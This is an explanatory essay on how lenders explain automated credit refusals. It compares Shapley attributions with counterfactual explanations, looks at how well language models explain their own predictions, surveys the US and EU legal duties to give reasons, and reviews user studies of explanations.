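A friend who preferred skiing to reading would go to the mountain instead of the cinema on a freezing day, but would still go to the cinema on a mild day. "Skiing" is therefore only a credulous reason, meaning that it changes the decision in some cases but not all.

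Nearly all existing tools produce this last type, including every method that looks for the nearest accepted input. For example, "2.5 more years in the job" works only if the applicant's income stays at $40,000 or rises. Someone with 5.5 years in the job and an income of $10,000 would score 24 and still fail. The sceptical reasons in the loan example are an income of $150,000 or 7.5 years in the job, because either is enough regardless of the other feature's value. They would remain true even if a new job reset the applicant's years to zero, but they require much larger changes.

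An advantage of credulous reasons is that every case has at least one. Amgoud and Cooper prove that an explainer satisfies success, novelty and weak validity exactly when it ranks the possible changes, with the valid ones on top, and returns the highest-ranked. These axioms don't determine how to rank the valid changes among themselves, so the distance metric and the order of priorities remain open. Amgoud and Cooper also suggest that people would prefer necessary reasons, where these exist, because they are shorter and fewer. That fits earlier research on what people like in explanations, but they didn't test the five types on anyone.

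### Attributions and counterfactuals of the same decision

An attribution gives a single list of numbers instead of many counterfactuals, but a large attribution doesn't mean that changing the feature would reverse the decision. Compared with Ann, the applicant loses 8 points on income and 4 on years in the job. Income accounts for most of that gap, but the applicant is 10 points short of approval. With Ann's income, their score would be 28, and the lender would still refuse the loan.

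A feature can also have the largest attribution and be irrelevant to the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues use models with three features, each equal to 1 in the case and 0 at the reference point. The decision is "yes" if the score is at least 1. Their first model is

score = x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₃ + 10x₂x₃

The case scores 22, and the Shapley values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 6, 6 and 10. Although x₃ has the largest Shapley value, setting it to 0 leaves a score of 2, which is still a "yes". This is because x₃ adds points only when x₁ or x₂ is present, and either of those is already enough for a "yes".

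One can instead calculate Shapley values for the decision itself, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. In this example x₃ then gets 0, as it should. But the same three values, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, also result from two quite different models:

| Score | Smallest changes that reverse the decision |
|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₃ + 10x₂x₃ | x₁ and x₂ together |
| x₁x₂ | x₁ alone, or x₂ alone |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + 3x₁x₂x₃ | Any one of the three features |

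In the last model, x₃ could reverse the decision by itself, but its Shapley value is 0 because it helps in some orders and hurts in others. In a similar case from the Lending Club data, only the loan amount and income could change. One refused applicant needed to change only one of them, and each had a Shapley value of 0.5. If the lender had set its limit 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed to change both, but the Shapley values would have been the same.

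These examples make a good case for using counterfactuals to explain decisions. But this kind of counterfactual still needs a reference point, because it replaces features with chosen values, such as averages. The applicant with fifteen explanations had one more credit line than the average applicant, and two of the explanations counted the extra line against the applicant. Compared with similar applicants whom the lender would accept, however, this person had one credit line fewer.

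Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020, *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*) tested whether the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were necessary or sufficient for a decision. A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it alone reverses the decision, and sufficient to the extent that the decision stays the same when everything else changes. On data about incomes and German loans, the top features were often neither. Changing features outside the top three produced more counterfactuals than changing any of the top three. This comparison favours the lower-ranked features, because there are more of them and they can change together. But it does show that an applicant who can't change the top feature may still have other ways to get the loan.

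They also studied a model with over 200 features that predicts whether a hospital will admit a patient. SHAP gave the most importance to demographic features, LIME to the patient's main complaint, and DiCE's counterfactuals to features recorded at triage. Changing LIME's third most important feature produced more valid counterfactuals than changing its first.

### When the lender retrains before the applicant acts

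Following the advice in a counterfactual can take years, and the lender may have a new model by then. Suppose it retrains and gets this formula, with the same pass mark of 30:

score = 2.5 × income (in $10,000s) + 3 × years in current job

The new formula still approves Ann and Ben and still refuses the applicant, who now scores 19. Under the old formula, following either piece of advice would have got the applicant approved. Under the new one, staying 2.5 more years in the job raises their score only to 26.5, which is too low, but earning $50,000 more raises it to 31.5, which is still enough for approval.

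To be safe under both formulas, the applicant would need 3.7 more years in the job instead of 2.5. Methods for robust counterfactuals accept a larger change like this so that the advice works for more models. *ElliCE* (2026), for example, searches for changes that work for a whole set of models that fit the data almost equally well.

How well such methods work depends on how the model changes. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compares them on four datasets, with five neural networks for each and eight kinds of model change. Guarantees against small shifts in a model's parameters were of little use for predicting robustness to retraining, and scores from papers that assume different kinds of change aren't comparable. A robustness score can also be misleadingly high if one ignores how large the recommended changes are and how many people get a recommendation, because a method could score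 well by giving advice only to people who are easy to help.

As a legal remedy, Wachter and colleagues propose treating a counterfactual as a promise. An applicant who makes the stated change would then get the loan even if the lender had since replaced its model. This would protect the applicant better than any robust method, but the lender would bear the cost if newer data showed the loan to be a bad risk. The promise would need a time limit. It would also need a list of what else must stay the same, since an applicant who stays 2.5 more years but takes a pay cut to $30,000 would score only 28 under the old formula.

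### Language models that explain themselves

The algorithms above run the model on each candidate, so the counterfactuals they report are true of the model at that time. A language model can also write a counterfactual for its own prediction, but it isn't guaranteed to be true. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* tested seven language models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, on predictions about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for every possible input and find the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and checked it in a new conversation.

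Without further instructions, the models usually gave valid counterfactuals that changed the inputs far more than necessary. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but they exceeded the smallest sufficient change by 16 to 50% of the largest possible distance. When asked what would have made it predict a price above $1.5 million, o3 often described the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That answer is correct but reveals almost nothing about how o3 predicts prices.

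When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest change in 15% of cases, up from 3%. When the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, 91% of its invalid counterfactuals failed every time, so unstable predictions don't explain the failures.

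Much stronger models released since this study may do better, although the more capable models in the study had no clear advantage. Running the model again on the altered input is an easy way to catch false answers, but it doesn't show whether a much smaller change would have been enough.

### Offering several counterfactuals

A lender could offer a varied set of counterfactuals instead of defending one. Wachter and colleagues think a varied set may often help more than the closest counterfactual alone, and Laugel and colleagues favour it because nobody knows each applicant's needs in advance. An applicant who reads "$50,000 more income, or 2.5 more years in the job" can pick the easier option and see that neither feature was the only reason for the refusal.

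Someone still has to choose which counterfactuals to show, since fifteen explanations would overwhelm most applicants. Laugel and colleagues found many definitions of diversity, some of which conflict. Two counterfactuals might count as different if they change different features, or if they change the same features by different amounts.

Stefanowski describes a way to shorten the list. Several algorithms propose counterfactuals, and the software removes any candidate if another is better on one criterion and at least as good on the rest. If the criteria are the number of changed features and the squared distance used earlier, the software removes "$50,000 more income" because 2.5 more years also changes one feature and is closer. But an applicant who is about to get a large promotion would have preferred the income option. If too many candidates remain, the software picks the one closest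 to a hypothetical candidate with the best value on every criterion, which requires another measure of distance.

A set of counterfactuals also reveals more about the model than a single one. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that counterfactuals can leak enough information for people to copy a model or game it. In the loan example, two are enough. If the applicant knows that the score is a weighted sum, they can work out from the offer of $50,000 or 2.5 years that one year is worth $20,000, and then find every other combination that passes. A competitor could copy the rule this way, and a dishonest applicant could work out which false statement would be hardest to check. The same information also lets an honest applicant find options that the lender left out. Working out the rule for a weighted sum of 12 features would take 12 such counterfactuals, and more complicated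 models would usually need many more.

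## What the law asks of a stated reason

A lender may have several true explanations of one refusal, and the law only partly limits which of them it may give. The relevant duties come from four laws:

- The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons. A federal rule called Regulation B sets out what these reasons must be like.
- The US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a lender that relied on a credit score to list the main factors that lowered it.
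- The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions.
- The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems.

The table shows how far each law settles the explainer's choices.

| | ECOA and Regulation B | FCRA | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it require a particular method? | No | No | No | No |
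| Does it name a reference point? | It accepts two and requires neither | No | No | No |
| Does it name a distance metric? | No | No | No | No |
| Must the lender disclose its choice? | No | No | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Could two lenders with the same model lawfully give different reasons? | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably |

### Specific reasons in US law

Congress amended ECOA in 1976 to add the duty to give reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency in charge of Regulation B, reviewed the duty's purposes in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to the court rulings and Senate report it cites, lenders who know they must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and applicants learn how to improve their credit and can correct a lender that acted on wrong information.

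Advice on improving credit and evidence of discrimination can call for different explanations, but lenders usually provide one short list for both.

Under Regulation B, the reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal. It isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach the pass mark or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. The official commentary, published as the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several rules:

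- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with credit. The commentary's example is the age of a car.
- If a single factor, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that factor.
- If an application goes through both a scoring model and a loan officer, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score alone didn't decide the matter and the officer then refused, they must come from both.
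- The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short.

The last rule means a lender doesn't have to disclose its reference point. It can write "income" without telling the applicant whose income it used for comparison.

The other rules do exclude some explanations. If the lender that took 10 points off the 62-year-old's score named only "length of employment" because 2.5 more years in the job would have been enough, it would omit the only factor on which this applicant fell below the average.

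The requirement to name only scored factors also affects how an explainer may fill in missing features. A lender that used the conditional value function could name a feature that its model ignores, which would break the rule. The marginal function is therefore the safer choice, although the commentary doesn't mention either function.

Neither the Act nor the regulation specifies how many reasons a lender must give. The custom of giving about four comes from the commentary, which says that listing more than four is "not likely to be helpful" to the applicant. This is advice rather than a limit, and it can conflict with the ban on leaving out a principal reason. If five factors contributed almost equally, the lender has to decide whether the fifth was a principal reason, and the commentary gives no threshold.

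### A method written for scorecards

The commentary doesn't require any one method for selecting reasons. For scoring systems, it accepts comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those at or slightly above the pass mark, as in the loan example. It also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison.

Official commentary carries more weight than ordinary guidance because, under section 706(e) of ECOA, a lender isn't liable when it follows an official interpretation in good faith. Two lenders with the same model can therefore choose different comparison groups and both be protected.

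In the loan example, the two groups lead to different top features for the applicant. The notices could still be identical, because there are only two features and each lender could name both. But in a model with 20 features, the two groups can lead to different lists of four, and an applicant may never hear about a factor that another lender would have listed first.

Even a lender that has picked a group must decide which people belong to it. The commentary doesn't define "slightly above", and it allows the lender to calculate the averages either when developing the system or while using it. Suppose the average applicant earned $70,000 and had 4 years in the job when the lender developed its formula, but today's average applicant earns $50,000 with the same 4 years. Compared with the old averages, the applicant with $40,000 and 3 years loses 6 points on income and 4 on years in the job.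 Compared with the new ones, they lose 2 on income and 4 on years, so the main reason changes from income to years in the job, and the commentary appears to allow either calculation.

A bigger gap is that both comparisons assume a scorecard, in which each factor earns its own points and the points add up to the total. If a lender instead multiplied income by years in the job, neither factor would have its own points, and the lender would need a rule such as the Shapley value to divide the total between them before making either comparison.

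For a scorecard, marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both match the commentary's calculation if they use the same comparison group. That calculation needs separate points for each factor, so when features interact and the two methods disagree, a lender can't use it to check which method is "substantially similar" to it.

The commentary also doesn't address random variation between runs. If SHAP software produces one list of reasons today and another tomorrow, the lender still has to give accurate reasons, but no rule specifies how many background cases it must use or how often reruns must agree. A lender whose reasons change from run to run would have trouble showing that any one list is accurate. It could reply that the differences between the top factors are tiny, but the commentary doesn't settle whether that reply is adequate.

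The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, and the amendment took effect in July. In August 2026, the CFPB's published commentary still contained all the rules described above, some of them in the same words it had quoted in 2022. The amendment seems not to have changed the rules on stated reasons.

### Factors behind a credit score

The FCRA has a narrower requirement for lenders that base a refusal partly on a credit score. They must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or up to five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The Act defines key factors by their effect on the score and requires them to be listed in order of importance, but it gives no formula for measuring the effect. So two companies with the same scoring model could probably list different factors, as long as each list reflected a real effect on the score.

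This list of credit score factors doesn't replace the reasons that ECOA requires. A lender's model may use the credit score as only one of its features, so the two lists can describe different models. An applicant could read that late payments lowered their credit score and that the length of their employment was the main reason for the refusal. Both can be true, even if one company calculated the first list by comparing the applicant with the general population and the lender calculated the second by comparing them with people who barely passed. The applicant can't tell from the notice which comparison each list used.

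A confused applicant has to ask the lender rather than the agency that supplied the credit report. Guidance from the Federal Reserve Board includes a required statement that the agency didn't make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it.

### The circulars on complex models

In 2022, the CFPB concluded in its circular 2022-03 that lenders have the same duties even when their models are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. A lender can't defend itself by arguing that it doesn't understand its own model, and it may not use a complex model if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons.

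An endnote to the circular deals with explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME, though it doesn't name them. The CFPB observed that methods applied after the fact only approximate the model. A lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The circular didn't specify how to validate one. The deletion tests showed that the result of such a check can depend on the same reference point the lender is trying to defend. The endnote is not quite right about every method. TreeSHAP, for example, is exact for a given background, though someone still has to choose the background.

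The second circular, 2023-03, concerned the sample forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. An appendix to the regulation already warns lenders that if the checklist omits the factor they actually used, ticking the closest item isn't enough, and they should change the checklist or add to it. This matters for complex models, which may use features that nobody thought of when drafting the forms.

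The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) lists both circulars among 67 guidance documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The Bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents during its review. It wanted to reduce the burden on companies and was cutting back its enforcement to what the statutes require.

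The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, stresses in its summary of the CFPB notice *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the agency didn't question the content of any of the documents. That goes slightly too far, because the CFPB complained that much of its past guidance had conflicted with the statutes, and it criticised one opinion about bank fees by name. But it made no specific objection to either circular.

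Applicants are still entitled to specific reasons after the withdrawal, because Circular 2022-03 mostly restated the Act, the regulation and the commentary, none of which the notice withdrew. That duty has no exception for complex models, so a court could reach the same conclusion without the circular. Other federal and state authorities can also enforce lending law. But applicants have lost the Bureau's stated position on explanation software, and the Bureau itself is, for now, much less likely to act on it.

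### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the EU, Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. This right applies at least to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains what this information must include.

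A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as too low. When CK asked for an explanation, the scoring company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

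An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The company provided nothing further, and the city authority enforcing the ruling accepted that. Even if the claim of "equal weighting" was true, it gave CK very little information, because weights depend on the features' units.

CK went to court again, and this court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

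The Court of Justice didn't adopt this list as the standard. It held that people have a genuine right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used and help them contest the decision. A complex formula alone isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.

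The Court objected to complex formulas, so a formula as short as the one in the loan example, printed with the applicant's 20 points, might well be concise and intelligible enough. It would also need no reference point. A lender whose model has millions of internal quantities doesn't have this option.

For cases like CK's, the Court suggested something like a counterfactual explanation. The Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The Court didn't specify which variation, so one lender could tell the applicant in the loan example about the $50,000 of income and another about the 2.5 years in the job. The judgment has no distance metric for choosing between them.

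It is also unclear how many variations the company must describe. "How far" could mean one sufficient change or how the result responds to each kind of data. The second reading would give the lender less choice, because it would have to describe both income and years in the job. Either way, a single counterfactual may not be enough, because "2.5 more years in the job" doesn't show that the lender also used income. The lender could fix this by also listing all the data it used.

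The judgment doesn't address whether a company must disclose how it selected its explanation. The words "procedure and principles" refer to how the company got from CK's data to her score, not to how it later chose which features to mention. An applicant could argue that "your income was the main reason" isn't intelligible unless they know whose income the lender compared theirs with. That argument seems reasonable, given the importance the Court attached to contesting decisions, but a lender could answer that the Court required only an explanation of the scoring.

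CK had received information that contradicted the actual assessment, and the Court held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain such a difference. The outcome didn't depend on a choice between two sound explanation methods. The ruling therefore protects people against explanations that don't match the decision, but not against a lender that picks the most convenient of several matching explanations.

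Austrian law generally denied people access to information when it would reveal a company's trade secrets. The Court ruled that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. The company must instead show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same applies when the information contains other people's personal data. A judge could therefore examine a lender's background data and check the choice of reference point, even if the applicant can't see the data.

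Lawyers and advocates have read the judgment in different ways. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) understands it to require detailed information on the data and formulas. That is hard to reconcile with the Court's statement that a complex formula isn't a sufficient explanation, and with the official guidelines it cites, under which companies don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation has to let people recognise possible violations of their rights, such as discrimination. The judgment supports this general idea but doesn't list what a lender must disclose.

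### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the law firm COBALT, Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness.

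The article doesn't define "main elements". A lender could pick them with a Shapley value, a counterfactual or a loan officer's judgment, and the article doesn't require it to name the method or the reference point. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so a bank that bought its model and explanation software must answer for default settings it may never have looked at. BEUC wants official guidelines on what an explanation must contain.

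Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC concludes that it doesn't apply whenever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. According to a contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc, this makes the added value of Article 86 questionable, but the article can still be useful. For example, it could apply to decisions that a person makes with the help of software, such as a loan officer's decision to follow a score and refuse a loan. The GDPR right clearly covers decisions that software makes alone, whereas Article 86 requires only that the decision rest on the system's output.

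It is unclear whether anyone can yet use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date stayed the same for every provision without a date of its own. On its face, the right has therefore applied since August 2026.

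A lender could dispute this by arguing that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in the annex, which already exists.

The lender's other argument is stronger. Under the amended Article 111, operators of high-risk systems introduced before the postponed rules take effect are covered by the Act only if the design of those systems changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this exempts every private lender's existing scoring system until December 2027, and for longer if its design doesn't change significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

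Article 111 doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. A lender that retrains the same kind of model on new data every year could argue that the model's design hasn't changed, even though retraining can alter who gets a loan and which features matter most in a refusal.

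## Whether a highlighted feature can justify a decision

A lender can meet all of these duties and still choose among several true explanations. How much this choice matters depends on whether the applicant wants to know why the lender refused them, contest the refusal, or get the loan next time.

| Use | What the applicant needs | Choices that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing why | The factors that counted most against them | Reference point, treatment of missing features, attribution method |
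| Contesting the decision | The data the lender used, and any sign of a mistake or of discrimination | Comparison group, treatment of missing features, which features to leave out |
| Doing better next time | Changes they can make, and what has to stay the same | Distance metric, target, list of changeable features |

An explanation can suit one purpose but not another. Suppose the applicant with a $40,000 income has been in the job for 8 years, but a clerk entered 3. With the correct figure, they would score 40 points and get the loan. A lender that compares them with the average applicant will name income as the main reason. This accurately describes the lender's calculation but doesn't reveal the mistake to the applicant. A plain list of the data used would have helped them more than any ranking of features.

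To justify a decision, a lender has to report what the decision was based on and show that this was a good basis for it. A highlighted feature can help only with the report. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". An attribution can answer only the first. For example, a lender that takes 10 points off everyone over 60 could truthfully name age as the main reason for refusing a 62-year-old, but this wouldn't show that the refusal was fair.

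### The argument from choice

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, doubt that such explanations can do even that much when the giver and the receiver have opposing interests. Together with the work of Barocas and colleagues, their case comes to this:

1. Several explanations that name different features can all be true of one decision.
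2. Nothing in the model picks out one of them as the real reason.
3. The decision maker therefore picks one.
4. The decision maker's interests may differ from those of the person it decided about.

If all this is true, people have little reason to accept that a feature justifies a decision just because the decision maker named it.

There is good evidence that several explanations can be true at once. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for every person in the German Credit data, using a common type of model. But some refusals leave little choice of explanation. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, an explanation that omits the bankruptcy is wrong.

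They also write that a unique, true reason for a complicated model's decision "simply does not exist". That is right about the main reason, because the model contains no rule for reducing its calculation to one feature. But the full calculation is still a complete and true account of the refusal.

The decision maker usually chooses the model as well as the explanation software. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, yet SHAP explained one of these shared predictions differently for each model. For a typical applicant in the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked with boosted trees also worked with logistic regression. These are single cases, so they show that the choice of model can change an explanation but not how often it does. A regulator could make some of these choices instead of the decision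 maker.

Bordt and colleagues contrast loan refusals with cooperative settings, such as a company that builds skin cancer software with the doctors who will use it. In such settings, everyone wants the most useful explanation, and having several to choose from is an advantage. But a refused applicant may use the explanation to challenge the lender, which gives the lender a reason to prefer one that is hard to challenge.

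The argument shows that applicants need a further reason to trust the lender's choice of which feature to name. It doesn't show that the refusal was unjustified, or that the named feature played no part in it. A lender with excellent reasons has just as much freedom in how to present them as a lender with poor ones.

### What a decision maker could gain

A decision maker can deliberately steer explanations without changing any decisions. Goethals and colleagues describe three motives: avoiding liability, promoting the decision maker's own beliefs, and making money. A bank that favours one demographic group could tell other applicants that twice the income would have got them the loan. An employer that doesn't want older staff could give young applicants advice that is easy to follow and older applicants advice that is nearly impossible, even if its model treats both groups alike. A recruiter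 could tell a rejected applicant that knowing Python would have got them an interview, and show them an advertisement for a Python programming course.

These scenarios are imagined, so they show that companies have a motive and an opportunity to behave this way, but not that they do. Goethals and colleagues add that some companies might select explanations for the public good, for example to avoid reinforcing stereotypes, but doubt that an unregulated company should have the authority to decide this.

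Barocas and colleagues give a subtler example, in which the lender chooses which interest rate its advice will help the applicant get. Suppose the lender in the loan example charges 15% to people with at least 30 points and 9% to people with at least 35. The applicant needs 2.5 more years in the job for the 15% loan and 3.75 for the 9% loan. If the lender mentions only the 2.5 years, its advice is correct, but the applicant may apply 15 months too early for the lower rate and pay more for the whole term of the loan.

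The interests of lenders and applicants also overlap. A lender earns money by lending, so it benefits when people it rejected return as safer customers. Their interests conflict most when an honest explanation could lead to a complaint, or when one successful application would earn the lender more than another.

### Why good intentions aren't enough

Even a lender that wants to help doesn't know which explanation would help an applicant most. Someone who is about to change jobs for better health insurance has little use for advice to stay in their current job. To give better advice, the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox, because the lender has to intrude on people's lives to respect their control over them.

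The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. If lenders looked at applicants' friendships on social media, people might start to choose or hide their friends for the sake of their credit.

The paradox applies mainly to advice, because a lender giving advice has to guess what the applicant would find easiest to change. The lender can report which factors lowered a score without knowing anything about the applicant's private life, though it still has to choose a reference point.

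### Replies to the argument

One reply is that human reasons are selective too. A loan officer who turns someone down mentions only one or two of many considerations, and few people conclude that loan officers can never justify a refusal. This answers the complaint that an explanation is incomplete well, but applicants can ask a loan officer further questions. Bordt and colleagues suggest that we trust experts' explanations because we can test them, and because an expert who keeps giving bad ones loses our trust over time. An applicant who receives a single automated letter can neither test the explanation nor compare it with the lender's earlier ones. A lender could allow some testing by letting applicants ask how the result would look with a different comparison group.

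Another reply is that a stated purpose can determine the reference point. According to Sarpong and Commey, an attribution should change with its reference point, and this is a fault only if the explainer doesn't state the reference point or presents the result as the only possible one. But a stated purpose often allows more than one reference point, such as the average applicant or people who barely passed.

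Sometimes the main reason for a refusal is the same whichever comparison group the lender chooses. In the loan example, the two groups are the average applicant ($70,000 and 4 years in the job) and those who just passed ($50,000 and 5 years). For refused applicants with 3 years in the job, the main reason under both comparisons is years in the job if they earn more than $50,000, and income if they earn less than $10,000. Between those incomes, the main reason depends on the group. When the comparisons agree, the main reason depends much less on the lender's preference, though somebody still has to decide which comparisons are reasonable.

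Disagreement between methods can also be informative. Sarpong and Commey would first check that both methods explain the same output with the same features, reference point and treatment of missing features, and that each has used enough computation. If the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients still differ, the model can't be a plain sum of separate effects, and the lender could tell the applicant that two features mattered in combination. Agreement doesn't rule out interactions, however. In the model x₁ × x₂ the features interact, yet both methods divide the credit equally between them when the reference point is zero.

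### Reasons or advice

Researchers disagree about whether explanations should mainly help people understand a decision or help them get a better one. Barocas and colleagues trace both aims to respect for autonomy. The first view holds that people deserve to know what counted against them, and the second that they need information they can act on.

The two aims can favour different features, as with the 62-year-old whose age lowered the score but who could change only other features. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh warn about the focus on actionable explanations, but most work on recourse has that focus. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) count more than 350 algorithms that generate counterfactuals. They also cite Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, who would treat recourse as a problem of making good recommendations.

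Separating reasons from advice seems sensible. A lender could give its reasons in one part of the letter and its advice in another, so nobody would have to judge the advice by how well it explains the refusal. But experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that understanding a decision can itself help people to act.

### Following advice or finding another way

Participants in these experiments played career counsellors for students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. Participants chose up to four courses so that the student's next application would succeed as soon as possible. They saw the employer's feedback and a three-semester timetable, but the software that produced the feedback didn't use the timetable.

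Each experiment compared a ranked list of the three most important skills with another kind of explanation. Half of the timetables in the first two experiments, and a third in the last, clashed with the feedback. With those timetables, following a counterfactual exactly took three semesters, although another choice of courses would have worked in two. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the other explanation first and the ranked list second.

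| Compared with the ranked list | People | Successful applications | Semesters needed when the timetable clashed | Preferred it to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 100 | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart of the skills' importance | 100 | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 102 | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

Showing people two counterfactuals led to significantly more successful applications than showing them the ranked list, but showing only one did not. When the timetable clashed with the advice, the ranked list led to faster plans than one or two counterfactuals, because most people who saw a counterfactual followed it closely. When the timetable suited the advice, plans were slightly faster with a single counterfactual (2.00 semesters) than with the ranked list (2.08). In both cases, about three quarters of participants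 preferred the explanation that led to slower plans, so preferences are a poor guide to which explanation works best.

The study's design partly explains the slower results for counterfactuals, because the clashing timetables made the recommended courses slow. The finding is that people tended to follow the advice instead of looking for a faster way. The participants were also planning for invented students, and people might search harder when planning for themselves.

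The ranked list also differed from the reasons lenders give. It ordered the skills by the model's weights, which were the same for every student, and one course always added one star. The weights therefore showed how much each course would help, without any reference point. A lender can't rank income and years in the job this way because they have no common unit. The experiments support telling people what affects the model's output in terms of steps they can take. They don't show that a main reason based on one comparison group would help as much.

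### Spotting a wrong decision

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested whether explanations help people contest decisions. For the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), they asked 8,860 adults to imagine themselves as five credit card applicants and to accept or challenge each decision. Two decisions were correct and three were wrong. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

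- a list of all the data available to the algorithm, with the averages for past applicants;
- only the features that the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction;
- these features together with averages and sources;
- the same again, plus the rule that had produced the decision.

The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives the figures from which the following shares of correct judgements come:

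| Explanation | All five decisions | Wrong data | Too much weight on one feature | Relevant feature ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 82.1% | 92.5% | 76.8% | 51.3% |
| Features used | 79.8% | 95.4% | 71.5% | 40.0% |
| Features used, with averages and sources | 78.8% | 95.3% | 70.9% | 36.7% |
| The same, plus the rule | 74.7% | 93.0% | 58.9% | 31.5% |

Belton and colleagues report that people who received more information about how the algorithm worked felt more confident about challenging its decisions but were worse at judging them. Nearly everyone spotted the incorrect data, and people who saw only the features used did slightly better than those who saw all the data. Flaws in the algorithm's logic were harder to spot. When the algorithm had ignored a relevant feature, about half of those who saw all the data challenged the decision, compared with fewer than a third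 of those who also saw the rule.

They offer two possible explanations. Extra information may make an error harder to notice, and people who see a rule may check whether the lender followed it instead of asking whether it is sensible. If the second explanation is right, an accurate account of how a decision came about can make a bad decision look justified.

The study has no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than nothing. The researchers used a simplified model of who falls behind on payments to judge which decisions were wrong, and a real lender might disagree. The explanations also listed every feature the algorithm had used for the decision. An explanation that names only a few of them could make wrong data harder to find, since people can't spot an error in a feature they don't see.

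A ranking of features can also mislead. According to the FCA annex, the explanation for one of the refusals labelled the applicant's lack of debt collection accounts "most important", but this had increased their chance of approval. Someone who looked only at the top of the list would not have learned why the applicant was refused.

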